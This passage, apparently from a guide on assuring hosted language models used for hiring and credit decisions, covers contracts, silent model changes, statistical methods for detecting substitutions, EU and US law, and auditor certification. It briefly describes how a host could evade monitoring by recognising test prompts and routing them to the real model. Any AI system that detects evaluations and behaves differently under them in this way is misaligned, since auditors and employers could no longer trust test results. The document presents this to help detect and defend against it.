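*Frontier AI Auditing* gives several reasons for secrecy, although most of its authors work for research groups, universities or assessment firms, not model providers. Details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Weights and training methods are valuable, and thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Privacy law can restrict access to training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. Providers may also worry that an auditor who works for several competitors will pass information between them.

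These are strong reasons not to publish a model's weights or the exact rules of its filters, but much weaker reasons to withhold accuracy figures for each language or the date and scope of a bias test, which would be of little use to a thief. A provider may withhold results just because they are unflattering. The software company should therefore ask for particular facts, and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, before it accepts that the information is too sensitive to share.

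### What to put in the contract

Where the law does not require the provider to supply evidence, what customers get depends on the contract. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends terms on security, logging, incidents, audit rights, data privacy, notice of changes and the end of the service. A small software company has little power to change a large provider's standard terms, but it can compare providers' terms before choosing a model.

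The right to test matters most for the interview scorer. The provider could mistake an auditor's adversarial prompts for an attack and suspend the software company's account. The contract should permit such tests within agreed limits, allow enough queries to complete them, and let the auditor report the results to the employer. A right to inspect the provider's own controls is harder to obtain, but an independent report with a suitable scope may be an acceptable substitute.

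Contract terms on incident notice usually concern security breaches. The employer also needs to hear about other faults, such as an error that affected scores in one language or a filter that stopped working for a week. Its contract with the software company therefore has to define an incident broadly and set a deadline for reporting it. The employer has no contract with the model provider, so the software company must also promise to pass on any warning it receives.

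Data terms should specify who can read candidates' answers, how long the provider keeps them and whether it may use them for training. The employer cannot assume that good practice rules out such reuse, because one item in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines has auditors check that providers use logs of model outputs to train safety filters, detect bias or improve their models. Outputs from the interview scorer may contain details of a candidate's work history, which the employer may have promised to use only for hiring. The same terms should cover the auditor's test interviews, to keep them out of the model's training data.

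## How long does a result stay valid when the provider can change the model?

Even if the interview scorer has passed every test the employer asked for, the results hold only while the tested combination of model, prompt, filters and documents behaves as it did during the tests. The software company can freeze only its own parts of the scorer, whereas the lender can freeze its whole credit classifier.

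### What can change

| Change | Who makes it | Would the software company notice? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model behind the same name | Model provider | Only if it reads the provider's notices |
| Retirement of the version in use | Model provider | Yes, if requests fail; perhaps not, if the provider redirects them |
| New serving software or hardware, or a fault in either | Model provider or hosting company | Usually not |
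| A new filter or standing instruction upstream | Model provider | Often not |
| An edit to the prompt, filters or documents | Software company or employer | Yes, if both record their edits |

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Later that year, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Asking for a fixed version of the model would not have prevented them, because they were in the infrastructure. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered system prompts for xAI's chatbot Grok reached its users on X three times in 2025, and that xAI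 blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### What the providers promise

Many providers offer snapshots, dated versions of a model that they say they will keep unchanged until retirement. They also offer names such as "latest", which they switch to a new model from time to time. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI's and Google's pages.

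| Provider | Notice | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates |
| Google | At least 2 weeks for previews, and 2 weeks by email before a "latest" name moves | Stable models "usually don't change" |

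Providers' practice does not always match the table. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice for models that appear to be generally available, and its list gives no reason.

On 8 October 2026, Google's service for developers began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks. Google used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example of a stable name, the kind it recommends for most live applications. A software company that had followed this advice could have found a different model scoring its candidates. The change may not have affected Google's cloud customers, since the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both older models as supported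 in mid-November.

For assurance, it is better for requests to a retired model to fail than to be redirected to another model. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error. The scorer stops working, but nobody gets a score from an untested model.

The same model can also have different terms in different products. OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before removing GPT-4o in February 2026, but kept it available to developers. A recruiter who pastes answers into a chatbot therefore has much less protection against model changes than a company that builds on the developer service.

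Providers soon retire even the snapshots they leave unchanged. OpenAI shuts down its August 2025 GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Anthropic retired its September 2025 Sonnet 4.5 snapshot after 14 months. An employer that repeats its bias audit every year, as New York City requires, can expect to audit a different model almost every time.

### How often do models change without notice?

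The best-known early study of this question, a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, found large differences on several tasks, but it is often misread. OpenAI had openly released the versions as separate models, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so the study did not detect an unannounced change. Some of the apparent decline also came from the later GPT-4 wrapping its code in formatting marks. The test counted that code as a failure because it would not run as written. This would have broken an application that fed the model's output straight into other software, but the model had not necessarily become worse at programming.

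Continuous monitoring gives better evidence. For the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where applications send their requests. Over more than four months, they identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance of going a year without one.

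This average is a poor guide to any particular provider. All but three of the changes involved models with openly published weights, which many companies host. The researchers detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. If those years are treated as independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 a year (3 ÷ 6.9). The 37 changes are also only suspected. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

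Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8 of them. Together AI's records show that one change occurred because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can look for changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the answers. Suppose the software company asks its model to choose between the letters A and B, 50 times on the day of the audit and 50 times a month later. The model picks A 30 times in the first set and 15 times in the second. A model's answers can vary from run to run even when the model hasn't changed, so the company has to work out whether chance could explain the difference.

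It can do this by mixing all 100 answers together, dealing them into two random piles of 50, and repeating this thousands of times. Then

p = shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one ÷ all shuffles

Here p is about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is a two-sample permutation test. The question does not need to be about interviews, because most changes to a model slightly alter all its answers.

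Researchers have made such tests far cheaper by choosing the prompts well. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their method asks several questions that each have a few possible answers, such as picking a number or a colour, and compares the pattern of answers with the pattern from a trusted source for the same model. It combines the results so that a strong signal from one question still counts even if the others show nothing. They tested it on all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, and report high detection rates from 250 requests per audit. The software company could use the answers its own endpoint gave on the day of the audit as the trusted source.

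Chauvin and colleagues use what they call border inputs. With the temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time. For a few prompts, two words are almost equally likely, and the answer switches between them. A tiny change to the model can make one word clearly more likely, so the other stops appearing. The researchers find these prompts by trying random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later checks need only three more answers to each.

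Log-probability tracking compares the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, instead of the words it chooses. These probabilities also fluctuate, so the method still needs a permutation test, but each reply provides much more information. In laboratory tests, it could detect a change in a model after a single step of further training.

| Method | Performance in laboratory tests | Cost | Main limitation |
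|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a few possible answers | High detection rates when another model replaces the advertised one | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | New settings can trigger an alarm even if the model is the same |
| Border inputs | AUROC of 0.90 | About $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Needs a temperature of zero, or close to it |
| Log-probability tracking | AUROC of 0.92 | About $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Only 23% of the endpoints tried returned the probabilities |

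The two AUROC figures come from different sets of models, so the gap between them means little. Both are good results for so little money, and cost is no longer a serious reason to leave a model unmonitored.

Access is a more serious obstacle, and it is getting worse. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its developer service, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the model ignores custom values. Border inputs depend on this setting, which testers can no longer control on some of the models an employer is most likely to use. Even when the researchers could set the temperature, they found no border inputs on about a fifth of 131 endpoints. Asking questions with a few possible answers is safer for these models because it requires only the text of the replies.

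Subtle model substitutions are hard to detect from ordinary text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could distinguish a model's writing from that of a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The software was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model about its size or precision worked less than 5% of the time. A host can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper copy, or by recognising test prompts and sending those to the real model. An established provider has little reason to do this, but a reseller might.

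An alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters, because a new system prompt, a new graphics processor and a new model can all affect the test in the same way. Alarms still help developers, as *You've Changed* (2025) argues, by showing them where to start looking when an application goes wrong. If there is no alarm, the scorer may still have changed, because these tests check only the model's first word or a short choice and don't cover the company's own prompt or search.

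The software company should therefore also send a fixed set of interview answers through the whole scorer each day and compare the scores. The comparison needs a strict significance threshold, because a daily test at the usual 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), and people would soon ignore them. At 0.1%, there would be about one every three years.

### How many cases does a retest need?

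Once the company suspects a change, it has to find out whether the scorer has become worse. Suppose the old version gives an acceptable reason in 95% of cases, and the employer wants to detect a fall to 92%. If the company tests each version on different cases, the number it needs for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08] ÷ (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 1,060

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many cases.

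Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number. Some interview answers are hard for any model, and when the company uses separate samples, one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. With shared cases this luck cancels out, and only the cases on which the versions differ carry any information. If D is the share of cases on which one version succeeds and the other fails, then

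n ≈ 7.85 × D ÷ (0.95 − 0.92)²

| Cases that get worse | Cases that get better | D | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.5% | 4% | About 350 |
| 5.5% | 2.5% | 8% | About 700 |
| 7.6% | 4.6% | 12.2% | About 1,060 |

The bottom row assumes the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, and it gives the same number as separate samples. The more alike the versions are, the more the company saves. Random variation between runs adds to D, so averaging several runs per case can help.

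Finding no significant difference is not enough to accept the new version. Suppose the company runs 350 cases, of which 9 get worse and 5 get better. The estimated fall of 1.1 points is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.9, so a 3-point fall is still possible. With 700 cases and the same proportions, the interval runs from a fall of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.3, so the company can rule out a 3-point fall.

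The comparison requires the old version's outputs, so the company has to save them before the provider retires the model. It should keep them on its own systems, because suppliers also retire testing tools. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026. If an LLM judge grades the outputs, the same judge has to grade both sets. The judge is probably a hosted model too, so it may also be replaced, and the new judge may be stricter. In that case, the company can regrade the old outputs with the new judge to make the scores comparable.

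Developers also tend to adjust the prompt until the familiar cases pass, so some cases should stay hidden from the people who edit the prompt.

### When the average hides a harmed group

A new version can leave the overall result untouched and still do serious harm. Suppose both versions of the interview scorer assess the same 1,000 candidates:

| | 800 men | 200 women | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
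| Old version passes | 320 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| New version passes | 340 (42.5%) | 60 (30%) | 400 (40%) |

A monitor that tracks the overall pass rate would show no change, even though the impact ratio for women has fallen from 1.00 to 0.71, below the four-fifths benchmark. Overall accuracy can hide the same problem, because a small improvement for a large group can offset a large decline for a small one.

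The retest therefore has to compare the versions within each group, and the smallest group determines how large the test must be. To detect a fall from 40% to 30% with separate samples, the company would need about 350 women for each version. With 200, it would have a 56% chance of detecting the fall. The company can improve these odds by testing both versions on the same women's answers, and by including more people from small groups than their share of applicants. But if it tests 23 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even when nothing has changed, so a single bad result calls for a second, larger sample from that group.

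### What should trigger a retest?

Many of the tests in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours. Repeating everything after each edit would be impractical, and the company might respond by recording fewer edits. The providers' advice is too general to solve this, because a customer could follow it without comparing results across groups. OpenAI tells customers to compare outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before they switch models. Google suggests that customers in a hurry test all "mission critical features".

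For the interview scorer, a workable set of rules would be:

| Retest | Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| Full | A new model or snapshot, including a redirected one; a rewritten scoring prompt; a new use or a new population of candidates | Accuracy, group comparisons, perturbation tests, security tests and red teaming |
| Partial | A new scoring guide for one job; a changed filter; an alarm from a monitor; a provider's notice of a serving fault | The fixed cases, plus tests of the part that changed and a comparison of groups |
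| None | A change that cannot affect what the model reads or what recruiters see from it, such as a new billing system | Nothing, but record the change and the reason for not testing |

A partial retest becomes a full one if any result falls outside the limits the employer set in advance. Small edits to the prompt can affect results more than their size suggests, as Karvonen and Marks showed with their paragraph about company culture. If the company is unsure whether an edit is minor, it can find out with little effort by rerunning the perturbation tests.

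The test should also be repeated on a schedule, even if nobody touches the software, because candidates change. They may begin using AI to prepare their answers, and a scorer that worked well on last year's interviews may then fail on this year's.

### Pinning a version

Staying on a snapshot, or "pinning" it, keeps test evidence relevant for longer. In hiring, if the model changes midway through a round, different models score people applying for the same job, and the employer cannot fairly compare their scores. Developers who use names that follow the newest model also cannot control when each update arrives. OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends its GPT-6.2 models for live applications rather than the "chat-latest" name, which OpenAI last updated on 24 November 2026 and expects to keep updating.

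A pinned application may miss later improvements to the model, including better resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic states that models it classes as "legacy" no longer receive updates. Missing these improvements matters for the interview scorer, because every candidate can submit text to the model, and it matters more for a public chatbot, which strangers can probe repeatedly. The software company can reduce the risk by updating its own filters without changing the model, but filters will not fix every weakness in the model.

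For the interview scorer, the better policy is to pin a snapshot, start testing its successor soon after the successor is released, and make the switch between hiring rounds. A serious security flaw would justify switching earlier. Waiting until the last possible day is the worst version of this policy because it leaves the company with the oldest safeguards and the least time to test the replacement.

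The notice period limits how much testing and repair the company can do before the model changes. Tests in the Singapore pilot often took two to four weeks. Sixty days leaves room for one round of testing, some repairs and a second round. Two weeks is barely enough for the first round, so the company should not build the scorer on a preview model or a "latest" alias.

The software company should look for terms that cover more than retirement. Useful terms would require the provider to give notice before it points a model name to a different model, adds a filter or switches to a compressed copy, and to keep both versions available for a period so that they can be compared. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, which could help an employer in the middle of a long hiring round. A small customer may get only the standard terms.

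The employer has a better chance of getting what it needs from the software company. The company's promise to pass on the provider's warnings should also cover retirement notices, with a deadline of a few days. The contract should also require the company to record which model produced each score, get the employer's agreement before changing the model, and supply the comparison between groups when the employer asks for it.

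## What do laws and certification schemes require of the deployer?

A contract gives the employer only what the software company agrees to. The law imposes further duties on both, whether or not either can inspect the model, and affects how much the employer gains by relying on an outside auditor's certificate.

### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act classes systems used in employment decisions as high-risk. The Act puts systems that judge people's creditworthiness in the same class, so the interview scorer and the credit classifier would both be high-risk in the EU.

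The Act uses "provider" for any company that puts an AI system on the market, or into use, under its own name. This section calls that company the "system provider", because the model provider is usually another company. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that a general-purpose model is not an AI system until someone adds other components, such as a user interface. In the interview case, the software company is the system provider and the employer is the deployer. The lender both built and uses its classifier, so it has both sets of duties.

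| Company | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Document the model for companies that build on it, and keep the documents up to date | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Software company | Manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records, write instructions for the employer, report serious incidents | From 2 December 2027 |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the scores, keep logs for at least six months, tell candidates and staff about the system | From 2 December 2027 |

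The EU's high-risk rules will begin in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, but legislators chose fixed dates, which apply even if the standards are late.

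As of December 2026, only the model provider has duties that directly affect what the software company and the employer can know. The Act lists what the provider's documents must contain, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input limits and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include error rates for each language or comparisons between groups, and the provider may protect its trade secrets. The documents go to companies that build on the model, so the employer has to ask the software company for them. Most free and open-source models are exempt.

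The software company's position improves in December 2027, when the Act begins to require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Act does not say how much access is enough, so a small company may still find the negotiation hard.

System providers must examine their training data for bias, which is especially difficult for a software company that uses a hosted model, because it has never seen the data the model was trained on. A clause limits this duty to test data when the developer does not train a model. A company that only writes prompts could argue that the clause covers it, but fine-tuning the model would weaken the argument.

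Providers of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance and then sign a declaration; the Act does not require an outside audit. If the interview scorer carries the EU's CE mark, the employer should treat the mark as the software company's own statement, not an independent test result.

Deployers that use a high-risk system to evaluate creditworthiness, such as the lender, must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary. Most private employers do not have to do this for a hiring tool.

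Other European rules already apply. Since February 2025, the Act has banned most AI that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, and the Commission's guidelines extend this to job candidates. The ban covers a scorer that rates enthusiasm from a candidate's voice, but not one that uses only a transcript. European data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to the interview scorer if recruiters nearly always follow its scores.

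The Digital Omnibus also makes bias testing somewhat easier. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias. Uncertainty over whether auditors could legally use data such as candidates' ethnicity has been an obstacle to this testing in Europe.

### When a customer takes on the provider's duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can become a system's provider without building it, by rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that sold the interview scorer under its own name would take on the software company's duties. An employer that asked a general chatbot to rank candidates instead of using the scorer would probably take on a provider's duties too. The chatbot's provider would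 then normally have to give the employer the information needed to comply, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

"Substantial modification" is harder to apply. It means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An employer might make one by rewriting the prompt to score "leadership potential", but not by correcting a job title in its scoring guide. A new underlying model is the most important case, because the software company can expect one almost every year. If the company describes in advance how it will test and approve each replacement, it has a good argument that the change was foreseen. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

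A separate test applies to changes to the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company does not become a model provider every time it modifies a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold, which is met when the modification uses one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand interviews would use far less. But Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. The model provider's documents might then describe a model that behaves differently from the one scoring candidates, and nobody would be clearly required to update them.

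### Mobley v. Workday

The United States has no general federal law on AI in hiring, so the most important test of who is legally responsible for a vendor's tool is a lawsuit under older discrimination law against Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

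In July 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal discrimination laws cover "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that agency depends on the function an employer hands over, not on whether a person or software performs it. She also noted that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring.

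During the hearing, the judge raised a hypothetical that applies to any tool the customer cannot inspect. In it, a vendor knows that its software rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using the software do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employers knew. Apparently, nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be either.

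The case has since expanded. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March Judge Lin allowed job applicants to bring age claims based on disparate impact. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal of that ruling. In June she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor is directly liable for its own conduct, so its liability does not depend on its customers' liability.

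On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news site's account of the filings, sets out the company's main arguments:

- Recruiters at each employer make the decisions, and each employer configures the tools differently.
- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the AI features scored or ranked them at all.
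- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others handed over does not include it.
- Applicants reported the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections, so their accounts are weak evidence of whether the tool made rejection more likely. The two arguments about missing evidence are stronger, and both are relevant to assurance. An employer that recorded which version scored each candidate, and how, could determine within minutes whether a particular person was scored, and the record could help the candidate as easily as the employer.

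The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated; the rulings so far concern what the applicants may try to prove. Even so, neither an employer that buys a tool nor the software company that sells it can safely assume that the legal risk falls on the other. The software company could argue, as Workday does, that recruiters read the answers and decide for themselves, but that argument gets weaker if the employer's records show that nobody with a score of 2 ever gets a call. The model provider is further removed, since it supplies a general-purpose model and no employer has asked it to hire anyone. The Workday rulings do not address a company in that position.

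A bias audit may also miss legal problems that don't concern bias. HR Dive describes a separate California lawsuit that accuses Eightfold of building reports on applicants without their knowledge or consent, partly from unverified outside sources. Eightfold could not defend itself against that claim by showing that men and women received equal scores.

### State rules on automated decisions

Some states have written the point about delegation into law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

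Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. HR Dive had expected it to take effect at the end of June 2026, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law's main provisions, developers must give deployers documents on a tool's intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a tool for an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and offer human review. For the interview scorer, someone at the employer must be able to reconsider a rejection on its merits. A recruiter who can see only a score of 2 and a sentence of explanation could not do that properly.

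California has two sets of rules. The first is the Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, which apply existing discrimination law to automated tools. They treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, and they require employers to keep data from these tools for four years. They make bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence, and a court may consider the tests' quality, scope and date. A thorough audit of a model that the provider retired a year ago would therefore count for less than a recent audit.

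The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring or lending. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people in advance, explain the process on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. The requirements do not apply if the decision is made by a person who understands the tool's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to disagree with the tool. A recruiter who reads each interview answer could meet this test, but one who invites everyone with a score of 4 or more would not. Whether the test is met depends on how the employer uses the tool, so the software company cannot certify it.

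### Bank rules on bought models

American bank supervisors have dealt for much longer with models that the user cannot inspect. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, expected banks to manage models they bought as they would their own, even when the vendor kept the details secret. The bank should get the vendor's test results and an explanation of the model's design and limits. It should check the model on its own customers, compare predictions with what happened, and plan for the possibility that the vendor withdraws the model. When the bank cannot see the code, it relies more on changing the inputs and comparing results with other models. Much of this resembles the black-box testing that suits the interview scorer.

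In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter, more flexible version. It still covers bought models, but it leaves out generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

If the lender is a large bank, the guidance covers its credit classifier, whether the bank built or bought it. If the bank adds a hosted language model to summarise applicants' circumstances from their letters, the guidance does not cover that model, although its summaries may change who gets a loan. The bank's general duties to manage risk and supervise suppliers still apply, and federal credit law still entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. It is sensible to apply the older methods to the language model anyway, though comparing predictions with outcomes will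 need some adaptation because a summary has no repayment outcome to compare it with.

### What different certificates examine

None of these laws requires employers to accept the software company's word, but few employers can test a language model themselves, so they may look for a certificate instead. The main certification schemes cover very different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certifier checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. It reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, and it returns each year during the certificate's three-year term. The company chooses which activities the certificate covers and sets its own risk criteria. The standard sets no minimum level of accuracy or fairness, so a company could in principle follow it carefully and still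 sell an inaccurate or biased application.

An ISO 42001 certifier assesses the company, and an accreditation body assesses whether the certifier is competent. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that Schellman, an American audit firm, sought accreditation because it expected clients to need help showing that they govern AI responsibly. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, so the employer should check the certifier's accreditation as well as the certificate.

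A product test examines the application's behaviour, as in the Singapore pilot or BABL AI's audit of Eightfold. It can produce an impact ratio or a failure rate, but only for the version and cases tested. It does not show whether the software company will handle the next model change well.

The newest scheme tries to combine the two approaches by pairing a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced the scheme with AIUC in October 2026. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

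*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover problems that older certificates miss, such as prompt injection and agents that take unauthorised actions. Auditors repeat the scheme's technical tests every quarter, which is an advantage over an annual audit because a model provider may give only 60 days' notice before retiring a model.

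| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Product test | SOC 2 with AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | How the company manages AI | What one version produces | Security controls, plus controls and tests for AI agents |
| Repeated | Yearly | When someone commissions it | Quarterly for the technical tests |
| Most useful to the employer for | Choosing a well-run supplier | Checking accuracy and group differences | Checking an agent that can act on the employer's systems |
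| Main gap | No measure of the scorer's performance | Little evidence about future versions | No area devoted to differences between groups |

The new scheme suits the extended interview scorer, which checks calendars and updates records, better than the basic scorer, which only returns a score. Neither AIUC-1's six areas nor SOC 2 is designed to show whether women pass at the same rate as men, so the employer would need a bias audit too. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, which the scheme builds on, and will take comments until 15 January 2027.

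### Who pays the auditor?

The company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* (Scottish Financial News) reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC were developing AI assurance services, and describes these as a significant new revenue opportunity. Firms that audit AI often also sell advice on it. PwC UK (2025), for example, offers both formal assurance over AI controls and advice on managing AI risks, and describes the two services as distinct. This separation is necessary because an auditor who helped design a filter has a reason to conclude that it works.

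Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. An insurer that also certifies agents has a strong reason to set a demanding standard, because it has to pay when an agent fails. But that reason applies only to losses that the insurance covers. Candidates whom a biased scorer wrongly rejects seldom find out, so they seldom claim and the insurer seldom has to pay.

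Roles also overlap at Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors. Fieldguide (2026) announced that its AI agents had earned AIUC-1 certification and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. An auditor could therefore use one certified company's product to decide whether to certify another. Customers ought to know about this overlap, although it doesn't make the result wrong.

Accountants reply that their profession has long managed such conflicts. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an AICPA manager argues that accountants' credibility and skills make them well placed to assess AI, and the article points to their rules on independence and licensing. The AICPA is not neutral, since it co-publishes the journal and now has its own AI scheme to promote. Licensing does mean that a careless auditor risks losing a license, but it has not prevented bad work, as the PCAOB's findings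 on suppliers' reports show.

Changing who appoints the auditor would deal with the conflict more directly. Several employers that use the same scorer could choose an auditor together and share the cost, and the auditor would then report to them. The auditor would still need the software company's cooperation, which the employers could make a condition of buying the product.

### Missing standards for auditors

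The UK government's 2025 roadmap aimed to improve the quality of auditors before the AI assurance market grew much larger. The government counted 524 companies in the UK market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projected that it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fell. Independent third-party firms made up a small part of the market. The roadmap proposed a group of experts to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards professional certification. The government considered formal accreditation of assurance firms premature and set aside £11 million to fund new methods.

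AI auditing has been slow to become a recognised profession. The government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026, and an employer still cannot look up an AI auditor in a statutory register the way it can look up a financial auditor. For now, the employer has to ask about the auditor's previous work, training and relationships with the software company.

The American debate in 2026 has mostly concerned the companies that build the most capable models. On 29 September, the White House released an accord under which leading developers agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that only accredited firms qualify. The criticism is still correct,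 because without those definitions two companies could both keep the promise with assessments that differ greatly in independence and quality.

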